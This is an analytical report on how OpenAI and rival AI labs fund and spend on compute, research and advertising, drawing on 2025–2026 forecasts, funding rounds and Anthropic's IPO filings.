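The table below assigns the 2025 costs to each explanation. Cost of revenue and administration count towards neither, because any organisation with the same customers would have to pay them. Ordinary marketing counts as competition. The calculation assumes that sales and marketing includes $4 billion for free users. The table also shows how the result changes depending on which explanation research and free use count towards.

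| Research counts as | Free use counts as | Mission | Competition | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Mission | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| Mission | Competition | 56% | 17% | 27% |
| Competition | Mission | 12% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | Competition | 0% | 73% | 27% |

Competition explains between 5% and 73% of the costs, depending on the assumptions. Moving research from one explanation to the other changes that share by 56 percentage points, while moving free use changes it by 12, or by less if free use cost only $2.9 billion. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

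Research matters even more to the amount OpenAI had to find beyond its revenue, because research spending equaled 92% of the operating loss. Bloomberg Law describes OpenAI's spending as the growing cost of safeguarding its lead. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, similarly calls it a chase for dominance. Both descriptions assume that OpenAI does research to compete. They may be right, but the leaked figures give research spending as a single sum and don't show its purpose.

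There is no evidence for dividing research costs equally between the mission and competition, which would assign about 28% of OpenAI's costs to each from research alone. The same experiment can also both bring OpenAI closer to AGI and improve next month's ChatGPT.

### What outsiders know about the compute

A breakdown of OpenAI's compute would show more than the accounts do. Epoch AI has estimated this breakdown for 2024, using documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year. The documents included forecasts for the last months of the year, and it is unclear how OpenAI distinguished research from training.

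| Use of compute in 2024 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | About $4.5 billion |
| Serving users | About $1.8 billion |
| Safety research | No published figure |

A final training run produces the version of a model that a company releases. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. These assumptions put the cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The estimate is very uncertain, but even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on research compute that year.

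*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, and so spend less on experiments. If so, OpenAI spends much of its research budget on finding out first which ideas work. MiniMax's share fits this explanation but Z.ai's, which is close to OpenAI's, does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

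Trying ideas first could serve either OpenAI's mission or its competitive position. A company that wants to beat its rivals has to try ideas before they do. But someone has to run these experiments if anyone is to build AGI, and an organisation without rivals would have nobody to learn from. The high cost of experiments is mainly evidence against the idea that a lab needs its money for a few giant training runs.

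OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks market pressure was one reason, because a larger run would have taken longer. Competition may therefore push OpenAI to spend less on a single model but release models more often.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. In 2024, research had the larger share. One would expect this shift as a company's products become more popular, which both explanations predict.

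The boundary between research and serving users is also becoming less clear, because OpenAI's researchers now use its models heavily. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day this way, and the top tenth more than $7,000, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. These figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own cost is probably lower. Even so, it would now be wrong to count all use of finished models as serving users.

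The missing figure for safety spending matters most for the mission explanation. In 2023 OpenAI promised a share of its compute to a safety team, but Fortune (2024) later reported that a lack of compute had held the team back. The closest recent figure is for a system that monitors OpenAI's riskiest AI work. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

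Monitoring would cost about $400 million a year if the system covered work that cost $2 billion a year, and $2 billion if it covered $10 billion of work. OpenAI has not said how much work the system covers, so outsiders can't tell whether it spends a large part of its research budget on safety or almost none.

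## What the size of the raise says about the business OpenAI expects to need

OpenAI raises its money from shareholders rather than donors, so it has to plan a business that can repay them. Its forecasts show how large that business would be and how much outside money OpenAI expects to use before the business can pay for itself.

### A gap of $278 billion

The Financial Times saw a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July 2026, with forecasts for 2026 to 2030. OpenAI expected its yearly revenue to rise from $36 billion to $350 billion over that period, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. The table shows the forecast totals for the five years.

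| 2026 to 2030 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $840 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | −$856 billion |
| Everything else, on balance | −$262 billion |
| Cash burn | −$278 billion |

The third row follows from the other three by subtraction. Compute would cost $16 billion more than OpenAI's entire revenue, so the company would need outside money even if it had no other costs. The remaining $262 billion of cash burn would go to everything else, including salaries and marketing. The $262 billion is a rough figure because revenue and costs don't always match cash payments, and because partners may pay for some of the equipment. If partners paid $100 billion of the compute costs, OpenAI would have to spend $362 billion on everything else to burn the same amount of cash.

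Revenue would have to grow by an average of 77% a year for four years. Steady growth at that rate would bring in only $760 billion in total, so OpenAI must expect faster growth in the early years than in the later ones.

The $122 billion that investors committed in March 2026 would cover 44% of the cash burn, or 31% without the $35 billion that Amazon promised conditionally. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also had roughly $40 billion in cash at the end of 2025. With that cash, the $11 billion from the autumn round and the full $122 billion, OpenAI would still need to find about $105 billion by 2030. The Financial Times calculated that the March money would run out by 2028.

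The real shortfall could be larger, because a five-year total subtracts any cash gained in later years from the cash burned earlier. In early 2026, OpenAI expected to burn $218 billion by the end of 2029 and then gain $39 billion in 2030. The five-year total was $179 billion, but the company would have needed $218 billion to reach 2030. The yearly figures behind the July forecast are not public.

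OpenAI has changed this forecast several times. The first three rows below are totals of yearly figures that The Decoder took from The Information. The May figure comes from *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

| When OpenAI made the forecast | Cash flow for 2026 alone | Cash flow for 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | −$8 billion | +$14 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | −$17 billion | −$69 billion |
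| Early 2026 | −$25 billion | −$179 billion |
| May 2026 | – | −$305 billion |
| July 2026 | – | −$278 billion |

In about a year and a half, a small surplus became one of the largest funding gaps any company has planned for. None of these reports connects the change to a new estimate of what AGI will cost. The Decoder points to demand, which exceeded OpenAI's expectations in 2025 and forced it to buy expensive compute at short notice. *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026) also cites OpenAI's price cuts, made in response to both Anthropic and cheap models that anyone can download.

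These reasons count against the simple version of the mission explanation, in which AGI has a fixed cost. They are consistent with competing for customers, but also with Altman's goal of universal prosperity.

In November 2025, HSBC calculated that OpenAI would need at least another $207 billion to keep up with its growth plans, according to Fortune (2025). HSBC thought the company would still be unprofitable in 2030, even with 44% of the world's adults as users. OpenAI's own forecast at the time implied a gap of $69 billion. The two calculations may not cover the same items, but OpenAI's later forecasts rose towards HSBC's figure and then past it. OpenAI's earlier forecasts were too low mostly because it underestimated costs, since its 2025 revenue was slightly higher than forecast. The $278 billion may therefore also be too low.

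### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion and back up

OpenAI has given very different figures for its compute plans.

| Figure | When it became known or OpenAI prepared it | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Late 2025 | About eight years | Infrastructure commitments |
| $600 billion | February 2026 | To 2030 | Planned spending on compute |
| $750 billion | July 2026 | To 2030 | Planned spending on compute, with new cloud contracts |
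| $856 billion | July 2026 | 2026 to 2030 | Planned spending on compute and infrastructure |

OpenAI's $600 billion spending figure could describe nearly the same plan as its earlier $1.4 trillion figure, although the drop looked drastic. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, reported that OpenAI had previously spoken of $1.4 trillion "in the coming years". Fortune gives the period as eight years, so part of that spending would come after 2030.

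An estimate by the technology investor Tunguz supports this reading. Tunguz added up OpenAI's deals with seven suppliers, worth $1.15 trillion between 2025 and 2035, and guessed how much OpenAI would pay each year. The guesses for 2026 through 2030 total about $644 billion, close to OpenAI's $600 billion. The yearly amounts are unreliable, though. Tunguz put 2026 at $14 billion, while OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for that year.

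OpenAI's planned cloud spending probably did rise to $750 billion. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* (2026) attributes the rise to new agreements with cloud providers, and adds that compute spending had caused tension between Altman and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer. Quartz (2026) gives the same reason and credits the figure to The Wall Street Journal. If Friar disagreed with Altman about the spending, the amount was at least partly a choice.

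The remaining $106 billion is harder to explain because both higher figures date from July. Stan notes that the February target was for compute, while the presentation covered computing power and infrastructure, so some of the difference may come from what each figure includes. OpenAI also prepared the presentation for a computing deal. Suppliers are more willing to build for a customer with big plans, so OpenAI had a reason to show its most ambitious plans.

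Plans are also different from contracts. In July, The Information reported that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Even if all of that were due by 2030, about $190 billion of the $856 billion plan would not yet have been under contract. OpenAI could still decide not to spend that part. (In early 2026 OpenAI also forecast that training and running its models would cost $665 billion by 2030. That was a forecast of spending, and the match with the value of its contracts is probably a coincidence.)

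Between May and July, OpenAI's expected cash burn fell by $27 billion, although its compute plans were growing. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the construction, while 鲍 suggests that sales were going better than expected. Both could be right, but higher sales reduce the amount of capital OpenAI needs, whereas partner financing only moves that need to another company.

Suppose a partner borrows $50 billion to build a data centre and rents it to OpenAI for $13 billion a year for five years. OpenAI avoids paying $50 billion at the start but pays $65 billion in total. Lenders still have to provide the $50 billion, which never appears in a funding round, so OpenAI's plans require more investment than OpenAI itself raises.

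### What OpenAI would have to earn

The price of a share makes it possible to estimate how much profit investors need. Suppose an investor buys at the $1.25 trillion valuation and wants a return of 15% a year for five years. The investment has to double, so OpenAI has to be worth about $2.5 trillion:

$1.25 trillion × 1.15⁵ ≈ $2.51 trillion

If buyers at that point will pay 25 times a company's yearly profit, OpenAI has to make a profit of about $100 billion a year, or 29% of the $350 billion in revenue it forecasts for 2030. Only a few companies have ever made that much profit in a year.

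The result depends a lot on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption | Value needed | Yearly profit needed | Share of 2030 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.51 trillion | $101 billion | 29% |
| Return of 10% a year | $2.01 trillion | $81 billion | 23% |
| Return of 25% a year | $3.81 trillion | $153 billion | 44% |
| Buyers pay 15 times profit | $2.51 trillion | $168 billion | 48% |
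| Buyers pay 35 times profit | $2.51 trillion | $72 billion | 21% |
| Investor bought in March at $852 billion | $1.71 trillion | $69 billion | 20% |
| 2030 revenue is only $200 billion | $2.51 trillion | $101 billion | 50% |
| New shares make up 10% of the company | $2.79 trillion | $112 billion | 32% |
| New shares make up 20% of the company | $3.14 trillion | $126 billion | 36% |

As recently as November 2025, OpenAI forecast the $200 billion for 2030, according to Fortune. Five years from now is late 2031, so OpenAI would have a little longer to reach the profit than the last column implies.

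The final two rows show the effect of dilution, the fall in existing shareholders' percentage ownership when a company issues new shares. If new shares eventually make up a tenth of OpenAI, the company has to more than double in value for the existing shares to double. Raising another $105 billion at today's valuation would dilute existing investors by about 8%. Paying staff in shares at the third-quarter rate would add about 4% over five years. The 10% row is therefore closer to what an investor should expect than the first row.

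OpenAI probably could not earn a 29% profit margin while doing as much research as it plans. In early 2026 it expected a gross margin of between 52% and 67% in the coming years. At 60%, revenue of $350 billion would leave $210 billion after the cost of running the models. A profit of $100 billion would then leave $110 billion for everything else, including training, marketing, administration and tax. But OpenAI forecast at the time that training would cost nearly $440 billion through 2030, including $32 billion in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027. The remainder averages about $114 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, so training alone would use up the $110 billion.

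Investors therefore need training to take a much smaller share of revenue eventually. This could happen if OpenAI's lead became so secure that it no longer had to replace its models every few months, if all the labs slowed down, or if revenue grew even faster than OpenAI forecasts. Investors have reason to prefer a secure lead. The Financial Times, quoted in The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026), suspects that OpenAI's great fear is becoming "the Lyft to an Uber or the Pepsi to a Coca-Cola". At this price, OpenAI would struggle to satisfy its shareholders from a distant second place, whatever its leaders' motives.

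The calculation has a serious limitation, because investors may not expect a steady 15%. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that OpenAI will be worth $12.5 trillion and an 80% chance that it will be worth nothing. The expected value is also $2.5 trillion. But at 25 times earnings, the successful outcome requires a yearly profit of $500 billion, which is more than all the revenue OpenAI forecasts for 2030. These investors would be betting on something like AGI, while others pay the same price for a very good software company. Nobody can tell from the price alone which business shareholders expect.

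### Who would pay $350 billion

No breakdown of the $350 billion forecast is public. The closest substitute is the forecast from early 2026, which The Decoder describes. The parts of that earlier forecast add up to $282.5 billion, consistent with the total of more than $280 billion that Ghaffary reported in February.

| Source of revenue | Forecast for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $150 billion | 53% |
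| ChatGPT Enterprise and other sales to businesses | $70 billion | 25% |
| API (access for developers who build on OpenAI's models) | $47.5 billion | 17% |
| Devices and other new products | $15 billion | 5% |

OpenAI is still far from the size of business it expects to need. Its revenue in September was equivalent to $50 billion a year. In August, it had given investors an annualised figure almost $20 billion higher, according to Landymore. The mistake damaged investors' trust, but the lower figure still fits the plan for 2026. OpenAI's revenue for the first three quarters was $22.4 billion, and three more months at the September pace would bring the total to about $35 billion.

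Subscriptions alone could hardly produce the consumer revenue. Only about 6% of ChatGPT's weekly users subscribe. If subscribers paid an average of $20 a month, OpenAI would need 625 million of them to bring in $150 billion a year. That is 23% of the 2.75 billion weekly users it hopes to have by 2030. OpenAI would have to triple its weekly users and roughly quadruple the share who pay.

Sales to businesses are growing faster. ChatGPT Enterprise and similar products brought in $2 billion in 2025, so their revenue would have to grow 35-fold to reach $70 billion. In February 2026, OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users. If it had ten times as many by 2030, each would have to bring in about $780 a year. That price is plausible for software that does a noticeable part of someone's job, but high for a chatbot that answers occasional questions.

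The forecast for businesses therefore depends largely on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI doesn't report them separately, because it sells them through subscriptions, business contracts and the API. In February, its programming agent, Codex, had 1.6 million weekly users, and it also offered Frontier, a platform where companies can manage "AI coworkers". According to Deutscher, Brockman said in November that growth had been slow in the first half of 2026 and then accelerated, partly because of OpenAI's coding tools and its ChatGPT Work application.

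By then OpenAI was making most of its sales to businesses, although it had expected consumers to provide more than half of its revenue in 2030. Anthropic has been particularly strong in selling to businesses. If the shift continues, OpenAI will depend more on customers who compare its models with a rival's before they renew a contract, so staying at the frontier will matter more to its revenue.

Devices are a much smaller part of the plan. OpenAI expected them and other new products to bring in $100 million in 2026 and $1.5 billion in 2027. The first device, possibly a smart speaker, could arrive in spring 2027. If devices failed completely, OpenAI would lose only about a twentieth of the revenue in the early 2026 forecast.

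### Advertising

OpenAI once called advertising a last resort (WrittenlyHub, *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort*). In January 2026 it announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. The purpose was to increase revenue and help pay for the rapidly rising cost of developing AI, according to a Reuters report published by Zawya.

By August, OpenAI was giving a different reason. Its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) said that ads "help advance our mission to democratize access to the best AI" because they support free and cheap versions of ChatGPT. Only users of the free version and of Go, a low-cost plan, see the ads. OpenAI's official mission concerns the benefits of AGI and does not use the phrase "democratize access", which is a much easier goal to link to advertising. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) called advertising "one pillar" of a diversified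 business model.

The forecasts are enormous. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports what OpenAI told investors to expect:

| Year | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion |
| 2027 | $11 billion |
| 2028 | $25 billion |
| 2029 | $53 billion |
| 2030 | $100 billion |

According to cafetechinenglish, in *OpenAI's ambitious (and unrealistic?) advertising targets*, only Google, Meta and Amazon would earn more from advertising than OpenAI if its advertising revenue reached $100 billion. To repay the capital it raised while competing with Google and Meta in AI, OpenAI would also have to compete with them in advertising, their most profitable business.

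This advertising forecast came out two months after the revenue breakdown, and it isn't clear whether the $150 billion from consumers includes advertising. It probably does, since both forecasts assume 2.75 billion weekly users. In that case subscriptions would need to bring in only $50 billion, which would take about 210 million subscribers at $20 a month, or 8% of users. That is not far above today's share, so advertising makes the consumer forecast look possible.

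At the end of August, less than 200 days after their launch, OpenAI's ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* presents this as bringing the 2026 target closer. If the target means revenue over the whole year, it remains very distant. Even if ads had earned revenue at the August pace since 1 January, OpenAI would have had about $0.7 billion by the end of August. To reach the target, it would then need $1.8 billion in four months, more than five times the August pace.

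The 2030 forecast is equivalent to about $36 a year per weekly user, compared with a little over $1 in August. The August figure was low partly because OpenAI had not yet introduced ads everywhere. To meet the forecast, OpenAI would still have to triple its audience and earn about 30 times as much from each person.

OpenAI's explanation that ads support free access is reasonable for the $1 billion it earns from them today, but free access alone can't explain the $100 billion it has told investors to expect. In 2025, OpenAI spent less than $5 on each free user. At that rate, even 2.75 billion free users would cost about $13 billion a year, less than a seventh of that $100 billion. Unless the cost per person rises sharply, as it could if free users get agents that work for hours, most of the advertising revenue would go to research, other costs or profit.

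### Investors who also sell to OpenAI

The high price paid in OpenAI's largest round is weaker evidence of a promising business than it would be if the investors could gain only from their shares. Most of the money came from companies that had other ways to gain. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed 90% of the $122 billion, and Amazon and Nvidia supply OpenAI with compute. 鲍 adds that Nvidia, the cloud company Oracle and SoftBank's data centre business depend on contracts with OpenAI for much of their future revenue.

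Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker has spent $3 billion and received shares priced at $10 billion. If the shares turn out to be worth $5 billion, the chipmaker is still $2 billion ahead, while an ordinary investor who paid $10 billion for the same shares would have lost $5 billion. The chipmaker can therefore accept a price that an ordinary investor would refuse, although it gives up the chance to sell the same chips to someone else for cash.

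Nvidia's plans for OpenAI came close to this arrangement. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would install Nvidia systems using at least 10 gigawatts of power, and that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". The letter of intent did not oblige Nvidia to invest. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia and the use of 5 gigawatts of its systems.

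Suppliers may also invest to protect the projects they have already promised to build. If OpenAI ran out of money, they would lose a customer as well as the value of their shares. Their willingness to invest more shows that they need OpenAI to stay in business, not necessarily that they believe it is worth $852 billion.

Bloomberg Law reported that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone. The milestone suggests that Amazon is interested in technical progress, and the listing suggests that it wants shares it can easily sell. Since either condition is enough, OpenAI could collect the money by listing, without making any technical progress. Deutscher reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027. Until then, it can't count on the $35 billion to pay for compute.

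SoftBank is paying in instalments and was reportedly raising about $11 billion in bonds to cover the next one (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*). The size of its commitment therefore also depends on how willing bond buyers are to lend to it.

### Cheap money and spare money

A company may raise more than it needs when its shares are expensive. At the March 2025 valuation of $300 billion, new investors would have received 6.7% of OpenAI for $20 billion, compared with 1.6% at the current pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion. Existing shareholders now give up about a quarter as much of the company for the same sum, so it makes sense for them to raise money while the valuation is high.

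A company may also sensibly raise extra money in case its forecasts are wrong, as OpenAI's have been. Its forecast of cash burn for 2026 has grown from $8 billion to $45 billion. A careful company with that record would keep a large reserve. OpenAI has done something similar with compute, and Fortune reports plans for almost $100 billion of backup capacity. That capacity could be a precaution or an attempt to keep chips from rivals, depending on what OpenAI does with it.

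OpenAI's two funding rounds in 2026 are the best evidence that the size of a raise depends on investors. OpenAI obtained commitments of $122 billion in March, but by early December it had secured only about $11 billion of new money in the second round. Investors had become more reluctant even though OpenAI's need had grown. Its July forecast of cash burn to 2030 was about $100 billion higher than its forecast at the start of the year.

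Some of the investors' reluctance had little to do with OpenAI's prospects. Landymore notes that AI shares had fallen and that Anthropic's stock market listing had just taken up $81 billion of investors' money. According to The News International, the Financial Times found that investors worried most about the valuation, then about OpenAI's ability to raise cash. The second worry can reinforce itself, because each investor who stays away gives others a reason to do the same.

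### What removing the profit caps changed

Before the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI capped its investors' profits, which put them somewhere between donors and ordinary shareholders. In 2019 it set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their investment, and expected to set lower caps for later ones.

Suppose an investor put in $1 billion, with returns capped at ten times that amount, and the investment grew to $15 billion. The investor would keep $10 billion and the nonprofit would receive $5 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep all $15 billion. A donor who gave $1 billion would get nothing back.

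The caps mattered to investors who were betting on AGI, but would not have affected someone who hoped only to double their money in five years. Suppose an investor sees a 5% chance of a 50-fold return and a 95% chance of just getting the money back. Without a cap, the expected return is 3.45 times the investment. With a cap of ten times, it falls to 1.45. Removing the caps therefore made OpenAI's shares most attractive to those who expected the most extreme profits. It also gave other investors an ordinary share that they could value and later sell on a stock exchange.

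The change gave the nonprofit a share of all profits in place of its claim on profits above the caps. Suppose the old caps had entitled investors and employees to at most $1 trillion in total. If the business were worth $1.25 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $250 billion under the caps, while a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion. If the business were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, while the stake would be worth only $1.3 trillion. The two arrangements would be worth the same to the nonprofit if the business were worth about $1.35 trillion. These figures ignore dilution and the Foundation's warrant.

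The old structure would therefore give the nonprofit more than the new one if AGI arrives and produces enormous wealth, as OpenAI's mission describes, but less if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company. The new structure also removes the level of profit beyond which investors had nothing more to gain. As ordinary shareholders, they benefit from further growth however large OpenAI becomes.

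## How rival AI companies with other missions spend

If companies with other missions spend about as much on AI as OpenAI does, its mission isn't needed to explain how much it spends. The mission could still be OpenAI's reason, because companies can spend similar amounts for different reasons.

| Company | Stated purpose | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Public benefit corporation that a nonprofit controls |
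| Anthropic | To develop advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity" | Listed public benefit corporation |
| Alphabet, the owner of Google | Google: to organise the world's information. Google DeepMind: to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Ordinary listed company |
| Meta | To build the future of human connection | Ordinary listed company |
| xAI | To understand the universe | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed company |

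Three of the five rows list benefiting humanity as a purpose, so those companies' missions overlap, and Meta and xAI are the better test cases.

| Company | Spending or commitments | Profit or loss | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $50 billion on compute in 2026 | Operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Shareholders |
| Anthropic | $895.4 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute | Operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 | Shareholders and customers |
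| Alphabet | $175 billion to $185 billion of capital spending in 2026 | Net profit of about $132 billion in 2025 | Advertising and other sales |
| Meta | $115 billion to $135 billion of capital spending in 2026 | Net profit of about $60 billion in 2025 | Advertising |
| xAI | Cash burn of about $7.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 | Net loss of about $1.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 | Shareholders, and now SpaceX |

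Alphabet and Meta gave these spending forecasts at the start of 2026. The xAI figures come from Bloomberg and date from before SpaceX took over the company. SpaceX has since raised $75 billion in an IPO that valued it at $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026).

Capital spending is what a company pays for buildings, equipment and other long-lasting assets, and only some of it goes to AI. Alphabet and Meta also buy computers to run search, video and advertising, and Alphabet rents computers to other companies. These purchases provide several years of use, while OpenAI's $50 billion mostly pays for one year's use of rented machines. If Alphabet spends $180 billion, half of it on its own AI, and the equipment lasts five years, the purchases from 2026 alone would provide $18 billion worth of computing a year. Equipment from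 earlier years would add to that. On these assumptions, Alphabet uses less computing for its own AI than OpenAI does, but still tens of billions of dollars' worth a year.

Meta's spending is the clearest evidence that a company can want to build AI on this scale without a mission like OpenAI's. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's need for investors, because Meta and Alphabet can pay for most of their computers with profits from older businesses, which OpenAI doesn't have. With Alphabet's profits, OpenAI could carry out the same plan without a funding round, whatever its motive.

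### Why the rivals are not independent cases

Companies may spend similar amounts because they copy each other. If Meta built data centres because OpenAI did, its budget would show how companies react to OpenAI but reveal little about what AI costs.

The labs also share suppliers and investors. Amazon has promised OpenAI up to $50 billion. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, according to Almazora. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and has a contract to sell Anthropic $44.9 billion of compute. When the same few companies offer money and chips to several labs, the labs' budgets can rise together even if their aims differ.

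Some rivals sell to each other. xAI could provide Anthropic with up to $84.5 billion of computing capacity through 2029, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Anthropic has also committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. Some of Google's capital spending will pay for the computers behind that contract, so adding the two companies' figures together would count that money twice. Google and xAI are supplying a direct competitor, which is evidence against the idea that each lab cares only about beating the others.

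A comparison of five companies would prove little even if they were independent. Suppose three of them had a public mission and were the three largest spenders. This would happen one time in ten even if missions had no effect on spending, because there are ten ways to choose three companies out of five.

### Anthropic's reasons for needing capital

Anthropic is the most useful comparison because it also states a public mission, sells similar products and had no profitable parent to pay for its start. It has also published far more about its finances than OpenAI has. In October 2026, it filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public.

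Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Willison (2026) found in the company's certificates of incorporation that the first version, from 2021, referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Neither version requires Anthropic to build AGI or be at the frontier.

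Anthropic's reason for being at the frontier comes from its strategy. The constitution for its AI model, Claude, calls developing a dangerous technology "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others (quoted in Lansing (2026), *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). OpenAI's lawyers made nearly the same argument to California's attorney general in 2025. Each company can therefore treat the other's spending as a reason for its own.

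*Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and listed safety research and interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) first among the uses of the money. That order doesn't show how the company divided the money, and more than half of its operating expenses in the first half of 2026 went to compute and infrastructure.

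Competition is more prominent in the prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that the company says it will lose to rivals if that plan fails. He also finds that Anthropic is unwilling to slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too. These statements are more credible than a slogan because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus. But the same legal risk gives lawyers a reason to list every danger, and nearly every company that goes public warns about competitors.

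Anthropic's outside shareholders have little power to demand more spending. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the directors, and the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, describes shareholders as supplying capital but not control. Pressure from outside shareholders is therefore unlikely to explain Anthropic's large commitments, although the founders still gain when its shares rise.

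### More than $100 billion for a company that had barely spent its cash

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Since its founding, it had therefore spent only about $9 billion more than it received from customers and other sources of income. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, partly because of the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. It also earned $1.1 billion in interest, which Kedrosky points out was more than its operating loss.

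In November, Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in the largest IPO on record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By early December its value had fallen to $1.4 trillion, according to Dina. Landymore puts the amount raised at $81 billion. The difference may come from shares that existing holders sold or from extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy, since the prospectus allowed for both.

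Including its listing, Anthropic has raised roughly $240 billion. OpenAI's main funding rounds from 2019 to March 2026, including Microsoft's $10 billion in 2023, total about $180 billion, of which $35 billion is conditional funding from Amazon. The first close of OpenAI's current round added about $11 billion. So Anthropic, which has a different stated purpose and a much smaller loss, has raised more than OpenAI.

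Anthropic's spending commitments explain its listing better than its past losses do. By the start of November, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure over the next two decades, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In July, OpenAI reportedly had more than $665 billion of similar commitments. The two totals cover different periods, so they don't show which company will spend more in any one year.

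| Supplier or type of contract | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Google | About $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion |
| One equipment lease | About $125.2 billion over five years |

The table leaves out more than half of Anthropic's known commitments, which totaled $518 billion in September, when Dina described a draft of the prospectus. About 80% of that sum either couldn't be canceled or had to be paid regardless of how much compute Anthropic used.

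About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, and much of its revenue comes without a long-term commitment, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). The equipment lease alone will cost about $25 billion a year. Anthropic would still have to pay if sales fell sharply, so it has good reason to hold far more cash than it is currently using.

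Long contracts also make compute cheaper. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than compute under its long-term ones. If the short-term price was 25% higher, a figure invented for illustration, the same compute would have cost $4.0 billion under long contracts, and the quarter's operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $430 million. A lab that can show suppliers a large cash reserve is better placed to sign long contracts, and it might want the reserve for that reason alone, whatever its mission.

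Rivals still affect how much compute a lab wants and how scarce that compute is. Anthropic says it has at times asked cloud providers for more compute than they were willing to supply. Other labs were bidding for much of the same capacity.

### Better sales or a cheaper mission

OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about 24 times Anthropic's. It was also larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding, according to the Financial Times, which Dina cites. A company's spending is its operating loss plus its revenue, so the difference in losses alone doesn't show that Anthropic found a much cheaper way to pursue a similar mission.

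| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating costs | $23.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

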